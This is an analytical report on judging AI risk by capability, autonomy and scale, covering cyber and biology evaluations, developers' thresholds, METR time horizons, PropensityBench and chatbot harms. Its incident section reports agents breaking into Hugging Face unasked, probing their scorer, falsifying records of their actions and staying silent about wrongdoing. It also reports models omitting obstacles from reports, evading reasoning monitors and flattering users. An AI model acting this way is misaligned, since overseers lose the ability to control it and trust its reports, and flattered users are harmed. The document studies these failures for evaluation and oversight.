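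Luck alone could explain the rise from three successes to six, because a model with a true success rate of 45% would get three or fewer successes in ten attempts about a quarter of the time, and six or more about as often. The first success at Cooling Tower is better evidence that the newer version had improved. AISI concludes that a model can become noticeably more capable without a new release. A test result can therefore go out of date even if the product's name stays the same.

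Like METR, AISI tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete, but it uses computer security tasks and requires 80% reliability. In November it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and the following February it lowered the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. It is hard to tell how much better, since only six tasks in the set take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI let the models work with only a small amount of text, because without that limit they succeeded too often for it to calculate a length.

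### Restricting Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem.

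The FFmpeg case allows a small comparison with existing tools. Kapoor and Narayanan expect defenders to cope because automated programs have been finding flaws for years, but here the model found one that such programs had missed. This shows that the model could do something useful to an attacker that the older programs had not done. It doesn't refute Kapoor and Narayanan, since FFmpeg's developers fixed the flaw after Anthropic reported it.

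Anthropic announced on 7 April that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available. It gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar models. By June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations.

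Anthropic stated that its safety policy had not required the restriction. It assessed the model against four levels, which covered known weapons, new weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but not attacks by people on other people's computers. Anthropic noticed the danger and acted on it anyway, which is much more reassuring about its staff than about the policy.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public on 9 June. It offered Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to approved users, and later did the same with the 5.2 versions. Anthropic had come to trust its safeguards enough for a public release, though the underlying ability had not fallen in nine weeks. In October it divided access for security professionals into three tiers, and they apply for the one that suits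 their work.

Restricted access also loses its value over time. AISI tested a leading model with freely downloadable weights and found it four to seven months behind the best models at computer attacks, down from six to ten months for comparable models released between January and September 2025. If the current gap holds, a downloadable model would match Mythos Preview's April results between August and November 2026. The restriction gave defenders a few months' head start, and whether it made people safer depends on how many flaws they repaired in that time.

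### Novices in a biology laboratory

In biology, written tests and laboratory tests have given very different impressions of what language models can do. AISI puts the expert baseline on its biology questions at 38%, and the best models now score far above it. If lack of knowledge were the main obstacle to laboratory work, a novice with such a model should do much better in a laboratory than a novice without one.

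Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The companies' misuse filters were off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

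The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. In the group with language models, 4 of 77 did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). Participants with models did somewhat better at growing cells, the easiest core task (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. A higher share of them also reached 21 of the 22 procedural steps that the researchers monitored.

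The trial recorded only nine successes in total, so its main result is very uncertain. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter or multiplying it by about 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the work was much harder than they or the experts they consulted had expected. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

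A statistical model combining all five tasks gave a best estimate of 1.4 times the success rate on a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers ran this analysis after seeing that few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered beforehand, but it is still the more useful figure. A modest benefit is likely, no benefit is possible, and a tenfold increase on this kind of task is very unlikely for these people and these models.

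Models that outscore experts on questions helped so little partly because participants often couldn't tell when an answer was wrong. The models frequently gave incorrect DNA sequences and named the wrong materials, and people with models ordered the right materials no more often than people without. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because videos show what healthy cells look like and how to handle equipment. Four in ten of those with models never uploaded a picture of their work for the model to examine.

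The trial doesn't give a worst case, as Hong and colleagues warn. The novices had only four hours of training in using language models, and a more practised user might get more out of them. But the researchers supplied a working laboratory and simplified some of the tasks, so even the novices who finished didn't show that they could do the whole job alone. The models were mostly those available in June 2025. People using Mythos Preview wrote better virus protocols than people with only the internet, which suggests that newer models help more, but Anthropic's test didn't include laboratory work. No one can tell from the 2025 trial how a novice with a late-2026 model would do in a laboratory.

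The evidence is stronger for computer attacks than for biology because the tests are much closer to real attacks. A simulated network runs on software, as a real one does, and the model carries out the attack itself. In biology, a person has to do the work by hand and could fail at any step.

### Capability levels in developers' frameworks

Several developers have written down in advance which abilities would make them treat a model differently. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes how this began at Anthropic. The company's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, tied each capability level to a set of safeguards, and Anthropic committed to pause development if it couldn't put them in place in time. The rewritten policy of February 2026 separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should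 do, and Anthropic does not promise to carry out the industry-wide measures alone.

Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, sets four levels. The table puts the wording of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) more briefly.

| Concern | Anthropic's level |
|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | The model can significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage |
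| New chemical or biological weapons | With the model, a well-funded team no longer needs one of a few hundred world-leading specialists to develop a weapon at least as destructive as COVID-19 |
| Sabotage by AI systems | People rely heavily on the system and give it extensive access, and it could plausibly carry out sabotage that permanently raises the odds of a global catastrophe |
| Automated research | The model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or AI progress has doubled in pace, plausibly because of AI |

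Anthropic rewrote the threshold for new weapons in May. The old wording also applied to models that "significantly help", and Anthropic had conceded in April that, read literally, this covered Mythos Preview and many other models, since they make any team more productive. The new wording requires more help from the model but covers weapons comparable to COVID-19 as well as far worse ones. Anthropic had explained in April that it was already comparing the model with a world-leading expert, so the revision mostly wrote down the standard it was using, though changing a threshold just after a model has come near it invites suspicion.

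The level for automated research is the closest to being measurable. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which multiplies effective training by 9. At double the pace, one year would bring two years' progress and multiply it by 81 (9 × 9). In November, METR found about two years of progress in one, mostly because of AI, which comes very close to Anthropic's description. Whether the finding meets that description depends on the earlier pace that Anthropic uses for comparison.

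OpenAI's framework of April 2025 had two levels. A model was High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open up new ones. OpenAI applied both levels to biological and chemical weapons, AI that improves itself, and cybersecurity, for which Anthropic has no separate level. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 set "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. One was for models that can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

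All of these depend on words like "severe" and "significantly", and Stelling and colleagues found the same across the industry. In December 2025 they graded the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere scored lowest, with 8%; the median was 18%. They wanted each company to state how much risk it would accept, then specify in measurable terms which test results would require which strength of safeguard. Every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would accept, and many thresholds had no measurable condition.

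Those percentages should be read with caution, because Stelling and colleagues graded what companies had written, not what they do, and gave credit for having a commitment rather than for its quality. AI companies have also had far less time than airlines to work out good measures. But inexperience can't fully explain the low scores. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

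Anthropic's later policy doesn't close this gap. The company now says AI is developing too fast to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a line, and asks developers for a convincing argument for safety instead. That may well be more honest than giving a precise but unsupported number, but outsiders can't tell from the policy alone what Anthropic will do about its next model.

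### What a capability result can settle

A convincing success in a test is enough to reject the idea that a model is harmless because it is only a tool. After AISI's results, nobody could reasonably treat Mythos Preview as a calculator for words, however it behaved in everyday use. Anthropic could also act before anyone was attacked. Such a test measures the danger much more directly than training compute, the proxy that some laws use.

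Comparing the risks of different models is hard. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang et al., 2026) points out that separate tests measure what a model knows about a dangerous subject, how well it refuses, and how harmful its answers are, often with different models and different scales. A regulator can't add up these results to find out which model is riskier. Using an AI model to grade the answers makes testing cheaper, but in this study the AI grader gave scores about 18 to 24 points higher than human experts did on a 100-point scale. The study therefore uses the AI grader to rank models, not to measure how dangerous any of them is.

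Capability also sets only an upper limit on harm. The actual harm depends on who has the model and what obstacles they face. Anthropic's policy sets "capability or usage" thresholds, and the sabotage threshold depends as much on how heavily people rely on a system and what they let it access as on how capable it is. In AISI's tests, people directed Mythos Preview to attack and gave it the network access to do so. The results show what the model can do when asked, but not what it would do unsupervised over hundreds of steps.

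## Autonomy as a criterion

A model that can break into a company's network does nothing until somebody runs it. Two products that use the same model can differ greatly in autonomy.

### An agent's loop, with and without approvals

Suppose a charity organiser gives an agent the *goal* of finding a conference venue in Leeds that seats 80 people on 12 June for under £2,000. The model writes a *plan* to search for venues, check their capacity, ask about the date and book the cheapest suitable one. It then writes its first *action*, a search request, and receives the results as an *observation*. It uses everything so far to write its next action, perhaps an email to a venue, and the loop continues until the model reports that it has finished or the software stops it.

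If the organiser approves every action, a task with thirty actions takes thirty decisions. Suppose the model mistakes a room that holds 80 people standing for one that seats 80. The organiser has a chance to notice before the first email goes out. If the developer instead has the software ask for approval only twice, once for the plan and once for the booking, the mistake happens between the two approvals and twenty later steps build on it. When the second request arrives, the organiser sees a summary of a cheap room for 80 and has little reason to open the venue's page. With no approvals, the agent pays the deposit, and the organiser may not discover the mistake until 12 June.

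The model makes the same mistake each time, but without approvals the mistake can spread further before anyone can see it and can reach actions that cost money. The organiser also depends more on the agent's own account of its work, which may leave things out. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that these two models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work.

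### Five levels of autonomy

Engineers graded automation long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for rating the risks of a company's own agents, traces the practice to a ten-level scale for controlling undersea equipment remotely. For language-model agents, it adopts the five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which are based on the user's role. That paper illustrates every level with the same request, for a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy.

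| Level | User's role | Who does the work | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and researches; the agent suggests searches or summarises pages | Control everything |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both edit the plan and divide the tasks | Take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and works, and asks for advice | Comment, pause it or request changes |
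| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it needs a password or a sign-off | Approve or reject |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report | Read the logs and press an emergency off-switch |

The model, its tools and the computer are the same in all five rows. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, which a developer can make separately from the model's capability. They also distinguish autonomy from what an agent can affect. An agent that runs unsupervised all day but can use only a calculator has high autonomy and can do very little damage. One with access to a company's files and email could do a lot of damage, even if it stops to ask for advice.

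A model's capability still limits how much autonomy a developer can usefully give it. A developer can remove every approval from a weak model, but the agent will fail unsupervised. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues in which higher levels of autonomy become possible as models become more capable. The test that Feng and colleagues propose shows how hard it is to separate autonomy from capability. Evaluators would first run the agent without help, then add increasing human involvement until it succeeded often enough, and assign the level based on the help it had needed. That would measure the most autonomy the agent can handle, which depends largely on its capability, but the developer could still sell it with more or fewer approvals.

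An autonomy level can also make an agent seem safer than it is. At level 4, users who approve requests all day may stop reading them. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that can earn money on its own once a user clicks "approve" is about as risky as one that needs no click. Risk therefore depends less on the level than on which actions need a person's approval, and whether that person has the time and knowledge to refuse.

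### The argument for keeping AI a tool

If autonomy is partly a choice, developers could choose very little of it. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) for neglecting this option. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his main example, Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he does. It scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and he decides whether to drive it.

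Karnofsky described tools and agents as both beginning by calculating which action would score best by some measure. A tool then shows the user the result, while an agent takes the action. Programmers can usually separate calculating from acting, so he expected that even AGI could run as a tool, which he thought would make it "extraordinarily useful but far more safe".

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, replied in 2016 with *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which argues partly on economic grounds. If a person's checks take up half the time of a process, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed of that process, and a competitor who removes the person doesn't have that limit. Most customers also want results more than advice. They use Google Maps to get to their destination, so a car that drives them there is better.

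Gwern also argues that acting makes a system better at answering questions. A system that can choose which data to examine, how long to work on a problem and which other programs to run should usually beat one that has to use whatever it receives. An agent can also behave as a tool by only answering questions, so with enough experience it should never do worse than a tool. Gwern doubts that human checking would keep a tool safe, because people check less carefully the more often a tool is right. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided the games in chess tournaments for teams of people and computers.

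Products since 2025 have moved in the direction Gwern predicted, including the agents OpenAI's own researchers use. According to company figures in a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), agents' running time rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, and by mid-October more than a tenth of the researchers had at least 16 agents running at once. If each of 16 agents asked for approval every five minutes, the researcher would get a request every 19 seconds. Nobody can work with such frequent interruptions, so most of the approvals have to be removed.

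People are still part of the process, however. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes humans as still central, with agents succeeding on their own at 79% of tasks in monitoring a training run but only 25% of those in writing code for the systems that run models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's staff similarly told METR that research there advances mainly with AI assistance and that fully autonomous contributions are still the exception. Removing the person brings much less benefit where the agent fails three times out of four. Karnofsky was also right that the steps can be separated. Software can still hold every action until someone approves it, but the wait sacrifices more useful work as agents get faster and more reliable.

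### What METR's time horizon measures

How much work people hand over depends on how long a task an agent can finish. The best-known measure of this is METR's time horizon, which people often take to be the time an agent can work unsupervised. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it is a measure of difficulty. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and takes an average of the times of those who succeed. The agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form the curve is

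chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is two hours and b is 1. The agent then succeeds at 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. It may finish a two-hour task in twenty minutes, since agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

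The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and computer security. They come with complete instructions, and a program can score the results. METR compares the human times to those of a new hire or freelancer unfamiliar with the project, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can replace two hours of an experienced employee's work.

The time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, is one of the last that METR's older tasks can measure. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary source, gives METR's corrected figure as about 12 hours and reports METR's estimate that time horizons have doubled every 129 days since 2023. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

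METR has too few long tasks. In January 2026, it had 228 tasks, of which only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and it had measured human times for just five of those. Timing three people on one 40-hour task means paying for 120 hours of skilled work. Agents also find ways to pass without doing the work. According to Metavert, reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

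Human time is also an imperfect measure of task difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), found that plausible errors in the human times could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The growth rate is therefore much better established than any individual model's time horizon.

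On real work the horizons are much shorter. Ramez Naam argues this in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from inside OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The task length at which they succeed half the time was therefore roughly two hours in October, compared with 12 hours on METR's tasks for a model released eight months earlier. The comparison is rough, because staff may have given agents harder tasks as the agents improved. But it fits with the results of Kelly Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), which tested six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. None of them met the group's standard for an employee.

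METR's own update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), drew a similar conclusion. Its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. One was to design a new test for AI systems, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the models' designs useful. For someone deciding how much to delegate, a long time horizon is good evidence only for work that a program can check.

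### A hundred steps in a row

A 50% horizon is also a poor guide to when an agent can work unsupervised, since few people would leave a payment system to an agent that fails half the time. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, all of them very short. If the illustrative curve above still held at 99%, an agent with a two-hour horizon at 50% would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person about 73 seconds or less.

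A small chance of error at each step compounds over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and can't recover from a wrong one, completes a hundred-step task only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

Real agents do better than this because they can correct some of their mistakes. When a program fails its tests, the error message becomes the next observation, and the model can try again. Suppose the agent catches a share c of its wrong steps and redoes them, with the same 99% chance each time. The chance s of getting a step right in the end is then

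s = 0.99 + 0.01 × c × s, so s = 0.99 / (1 − 0.01c).

| Share of errors the agent catches | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Half | 60% |
| Nine in ten | 90% |
| 99 in 100 | 99% |

An agent can become much more dependable by getting better at noticing its mistakes, even if it makes just as many. Noticing them is easiest in programming, where tests give quick and clear feedback, and much harder when the only sign of a mistake is a disappointed customer a month later.

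Some mistakes also can't be corrected once they are made. If five of the hundred steps are payments, the agent gets all five right only about 95% of the time, however quickly it notices a mistake. Even if it corrects nine in ten of its errors on the other 95 steps, it completes the whole task without an uncorrected error only 86% of the time. A person who has time to approve only five steps should approve the payments.

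The table is based on the assumption that errors are random, so that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. METR's results only partly support this. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would help only with the mixed third. A model that fails the same way every time may also overlook the mistake when it checks its own work, so an independent check by a person or another program is more useful than another attempt.

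### What a model can do and what it tends to do

An agent could carry out every step correctly and still take steps that nobody wanted. Capability tests don't measure its propensity to do so.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models will choose harmful tools. Its 979 scenarios cover computer security, biology, chemistry, and AI systems that copy themselves or acquire resources. Each scenario gives a model a job and two tools that could complete it, one safe and one harmful. The instructions forbid the harmful tool and describe the damage it would do. Both tools are simulated, so a model needs no dangerous skill to choose the harmful one, and the researchers can observe its choice separately from its ability.

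Every correct use of the safe tool returns an error, and the model is told that the fault lies in the underlying system, so trying to fix it is pointless. Messages then put increasing pressure on the model to finish, for example by warning about a deadline or a shortage of money. The six kinds of pressure make 5,874 tests in all. A model passes if it keeps avoiding the forbidden tool, even though it never completes the job.

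Under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest propensity score, which measures how readily a model chooses the harmful tool, at 79.0%, and OpenAI's o3 had the lowest. When only the tools' names were changed, o4-mini's score rose from 15.8% with an obviously alarming name on the harmful tool to 59.3% with a harmless-sounding one. The tool's description and the warning about its consequences stayed the same. Much of o4-mini's caution apparently depended on the name, and few dangerous functions in real systems have alarming names.

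Sehwag and colleagues also found that a model's general capability was a poor predictor of its propensity, so a developer can't assume that a more capable model will behave better or worse. Their test is closer to a stress test, and its scores don't estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, where safe tools usually work and agents don't receive a dozen increasingly urgent messages. The models are from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to test this way, because a model that recognises a test may behave better there than elsewhere. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did.

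### The 2026 incidents

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during OpenAI's own cybersecurity tests. Nobody had asked them to do this, and the harm occurred outside any simulation. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days investigating and published 91 pages. *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* (Newton, 2026) explains that their findings corrected Newton's earlier reporting. He had believed that the agents attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test, but they already had a way to get them. Most of the agents that took part were collecting information about the program that scored them, in case it checked how they had reached their answers. The program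 didn't check this, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

The investigators also found that agents had falsified records of what they had done. They searched the transcripts and found between three and six cases in which an agent briefly raised the possibility, in its written reasoning, of alerting a person to hacking, cheating or other unwanted behaviour, but none of those agents did so.

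OpenAI then announced changes to its research systems, testing and monitoring. It later reported that the time its researchers spent on safety and alignment had grown by 77% between January and September, and had grown faster after its response to the incident.

AISI reported a smaller case from its own cyber testing, with 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8% of runs. With so few runs, the true rate under those conditions could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 14%. The figure is useful because it includes the runs in which nothing went wrong, which news reports about an incident usually leave out. It doesn't give a rate for agents doing routine tasks such as booking conference rooms, because testers had assigned these agents to carry out computer attacks.

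### Alignment, security or misleading description

*Alignment* means making a model's tendencies match what its developers and users intend. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, considers the Hugging Face attack mainly a failure of alignment, and a very serious one. Newton quotes her as saying that it feels "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. She fears that agents could set up a *rogue deployment*, in which they keep running inside an AI company without its knowledge. In August she thought the leading agents would probably be able to do this within six months.

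The falsified records are her best evidence, because they would be worrying no matter how poor OpenAI's security was. Her 50% is harder to use because it describes how far agents have come, rather than a probability. The remaining steps include staying hidden for a long time, recruiting later models and disabling a company's monitoring, and nobody has reported agents doing all of these.

Many security professionals see the incident as ordinary negligence. Companies have long known to limit what untrusted software can reach, and on this view OpenAI failed to do so. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) largely agree in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They think known methods would have prevented the attack and that companies should be liable for what their agents do. But they argue that *control* methods, which limit and monitor what agents can do even if the agents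 have bad tendencies, will keep up with more capable agents only if companies and governments invest in them. They expect extra money to achieve more in control than in alignment.

They also concede that their original essay on AI as normal technology paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are still developing and testing a model, and that it was too confident companies would take basic precautions. This concession is substantial because their case for keeping control of AI relies on organisations wanting to keep it. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to avoid breaking into another company, but its precautions still failed.

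Kapoor and Narayanan find it somewhat reassuring that people noticed the behaviour while agents were still bad at hiding their traces and far from causing serious harm. That is true of the known cases, but the investigators used one of OpenAI's own models, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse the transcripts, and admitted they could not rule out that it had misled them.

A third objection is to the way people describe the incident. In late August the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a popular account in which agents formed "civilisations", felt excitement and sacrificed themselves for one another. *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a reply by Anil Seth, who studies consciousness. Seth wrote that the agents are software that feels nothing and cannot die because it was never alive. He thinks such language distracts people from OpenAI's lax precautions,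 misleads them about why the agents acted as they did, and encourages calls for AI rights.

Seth is right that nothing in the evidence requires feelings, and "sacrifice" is a poor description of a program that ends its run early. But he also compares agents to water flowing downhill, because they follow their code. Nobody at OpenAI wrote code instructing agents to attack Hugging Face. The behaviour came from training and circumstances, and people failed to predict it, which is what matters for risk. PropensityBench measures such tendencies without assuming that a model feels or wants anything. Better language would make the incident easier to understand, but it would not make the break-in less serious.

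The first two explanations are compatible, because the attack needed both agents that tended to act this way and a system that let them. But they lead to different predictions about what will happen once companies take proper precautions. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, unsanctioned actions should become rare and remain easy to detect, even as agents improve. If Cotra is right, agents will keep attempting them and will get better at hiding the attempts. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra offer a little early support for Cotra's explanation. In some of them, the model evaded monitoring of its written reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra did. Such monitoring is one of the main ways developers now find out what an agent is doing.

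## Scale of deployment as a criterion

A chatbot can do a great deal of harm if hundreds of millions of people use it. This is true even if it has very little autonomy, because it only writes replies that people are free to ignore, and even if it has none of the abilities that dangerous-capability tests measure.

For a harm that happens in many separate incidents,

expected harm = users × uses per user × rate of harm per use × severity.

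Suppose a chatbot misreads a bank's terms once in a thousand conversations, and each mistake costs the customer £5. If 1,000 customers each use it ten times a year, the mistakes cost them £50 in total. If 100 million customers do, the mistakes cost £5 million, although the software and its error rate are the same.

Carlini (2025), in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, expects losses of this kind because companies trying to save money will give AI systems jobs beyond their abilities. He worries more about a billion dollars of harm spread over a few hundred million people than about a single failure that costs billions, which companies will presumably guard against. Split among 300 million people, a billion dollars is about $3.30 each, which hardly anyone would report or sue over.

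### The update that flattered users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most people then used in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. In training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The company thinks this change and several others, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the reward that had kept sycophancy in check.

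OpenAI's tests before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. A bigger trial of the same kind probably wouldn't have helped, because it would have shown again that people liked the replies.

The update reached all users over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had noticed a problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

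At the time, OpenAI counted 500 million weekly ChatGPT users. Its account gives no rate of harm for those days, so these numbers are only illustrative. If 200 million people had five conversations each with the updated model, and one conversation in a million led someone to do something seriously harmful, such as stopping a medicine they needed, there would have been 1,000 such cases in under a week. A start-up with 20,000 users and the same faulty model would most likely have had none.

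A model doesn't need any dangerous capability to agree with people. OpenAI's safety tests focused on what a malicious user might do with the model, but the people at risk in this case were ordinary users asking for advice.

### Signs of distress among weekly users

Six months later, OpenAI estimated the share of users whose conversations show signs of serious distress. The table gives the shares from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) and the corresponding numbers of people, which The Decoder calculated from roughly 800 million weekly users.

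| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

One person can appear in more than one row, so adding the rows wouldn't give the total number of people. Multiplying a weekly figure by 52 wouldn't give a yearly figure either, because many of the same people may appear week after week.

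The shares are also uncertain, as OpenAI warns. If one person in 10,000 has a disease, a test that always detects it but wrongly flags 0.1% of healthy people will flag about ten healthy people for each sick one. OpenAI's search for rare conversations has the same problem, and it also misses people who never type what they are feeling.

These figures describe October 2025 and shouldn't be used as estimates for later dates. ChatGPT's weekly users had grown by 60% in the previous six months, and the models, safeguards and mix of users have all changed since. At a billion weekly users, a share of 0.15% would be 1.5 million people, but the share may have changed.

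The figures also don't count people whom ChatGPT harmed. Some people were in distress before they opened the app, and may have opened it for that reason. To count those harmed, researchers would need to know how the same people would have fared without a chatbot. Suppose ChatGPT's replies left 1% of the 1.2 million people with suicidal signs worse off than they would have been, and 2% better off. That would be 12,000 people harmed and 24,000 helped in that week. OpenAI's published share would be the same if those two numbers were swapped.

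OpenAI's tests of the replies don't fill this gap. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, automated grading rated the updated GPT-5 as behaving as intended 91% of the time, up from 77%. Multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.2 million wouldn't give the number of people harmed, because OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to go wrong, and a poor reply doesn't always hurt anyone. Clinicians who rated the same replies agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

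### Whether chatbots cause the harm

Randomised trials are the best way to separate cause from coincidence, but so far they have measured fairly mild outcomes. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to use a chatbot by text or voice, and to have different kinds of conversation with it, for four weeks. They found that these assignments had no significant effects on loneliness, social contact or dependence. But *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) points out that everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial couldn't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

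Trials that vary how much a chatbot flatters users are good evidence that sycophancy affects ordinary people, though they don't show that it makes anyone ill. Cheng, Lee and colleagues published *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* in *Science* in 2026. Ibrahim and seven co-authors (2026) ran five experiments with 3,075 people, including one that lasted three weeks. Flattering AI immediately gave users the kind of emotional support they usually associate with close friends and family, and over the three weeks it changed how they approached those relationships.

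Psychosis is too rare to study in trials of this size. At OpenAI's rate of 0.07%, a group of 981 people would include less than one person a week with signs of psychosis or mania. Researchers therefore have to rely on medical records and individual reports. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of the health records of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients, which found 38 whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed them, most often by worsening their delusions. The researchers stress that this doesn't prove a causal link. They also expect that they missed many cases, since they could find only those that staff had written down. Some patients used chatbots in ways that might help, such as to understand their symptoms.

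Most of those patients were already ill before they used a chatbot, so their records can't show whether chatbots make healthy people ill. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 reports of harm. In 32.4% the person had a previous mental illness, and in 44.9% the report suggested a first mental illness. People submitted these reports because they believed a chatbot had done harm, so the 44.9% figure can't be applied to users in general.

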